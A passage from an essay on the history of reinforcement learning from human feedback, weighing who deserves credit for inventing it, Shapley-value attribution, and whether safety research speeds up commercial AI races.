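In 2026 another writer described a different danger, that without regulation, safety research could make the leading company more reckless. Only careful companies would adopt new safeguards, which would slow them down. Reckless companies would ignore the research, pull ahead, attract more investment, and use their better models to improve faster. The writer recommended moving money and people from technical work to policy, and thought the argument's weakest step was the assumption that careful companies are slower.

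Meta and Alibaba adopted RLHF quickly, without any law requiring it, because it improved their products. That commercial motive worries Habryka. Safety research that helps sales spreads across the industry but also speeds it up, while safety research that costs money may stay with the companies that care most about safety. Amodei's answer is that companies also copy safeguards to avoid looking irresponsible, which he calls a "race to the top". His example is interpretability teams at other companies.

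### Who gets called the inventor

Dario Amodei's personal website calls him "the co-inventor of reinforcement learning from human feedback". The Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, gives him the same title in its profile *Dario Amodei*. The 2025 critic said Christiano had invented RLHF.

These descriptions are generous. Christiano, Amodei and their co-authors claimed only to have scaled up the Paris group's approach, and Christian Daniel and colleagues had already used a reward model to train a robot in 2014. "Co-inventor" is fair if it refers to the version with deep networks.

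The earlier researchers have received most of their credit in reference lists, such as those in papers by the Heidelberg translation researchers and DeepMind's playroom team. But by the time RLHF reached products, developers such as Alibaba usually traced it back no further than 2017. This is normal in science, because people cite the version they used. As a result, a reader who follows the citations back from ChatGPT finds mainly the work of safety-motivated researchers and may conclude that the idea started with them.

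Asking what would be missing without each contributor gives especially little credit to people who had an idea at the same time as others, as the French and German groups did with comparisons in 2011. Suppose a company can build a product worth 12 units of credit if at least one of the groups has published. If one group had never existed, the other's paper would have been enough, so this method gives each group nothing and the company all 12. The Shapley value gives the company 8 and each group 2, which reflects that somebody had to supply the idea, even though neither group was essential.

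Giving the earlier researchers more credit raises the question of whether they also share the blame. Their causal contribution is the same whether the result is good or bad, but blame usually also depends on what people could have foreseen. Knox and Stone had no reason in 2008 to expect that teaching an agent to play Tetris would help to start a race between Google and Microsoft. The safety-motivated researchers were better placed to foresee harm because studying the dangers of AI was their job. Habryka also says he had been telling some of them for two years before ChatGPT's success that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling AI.
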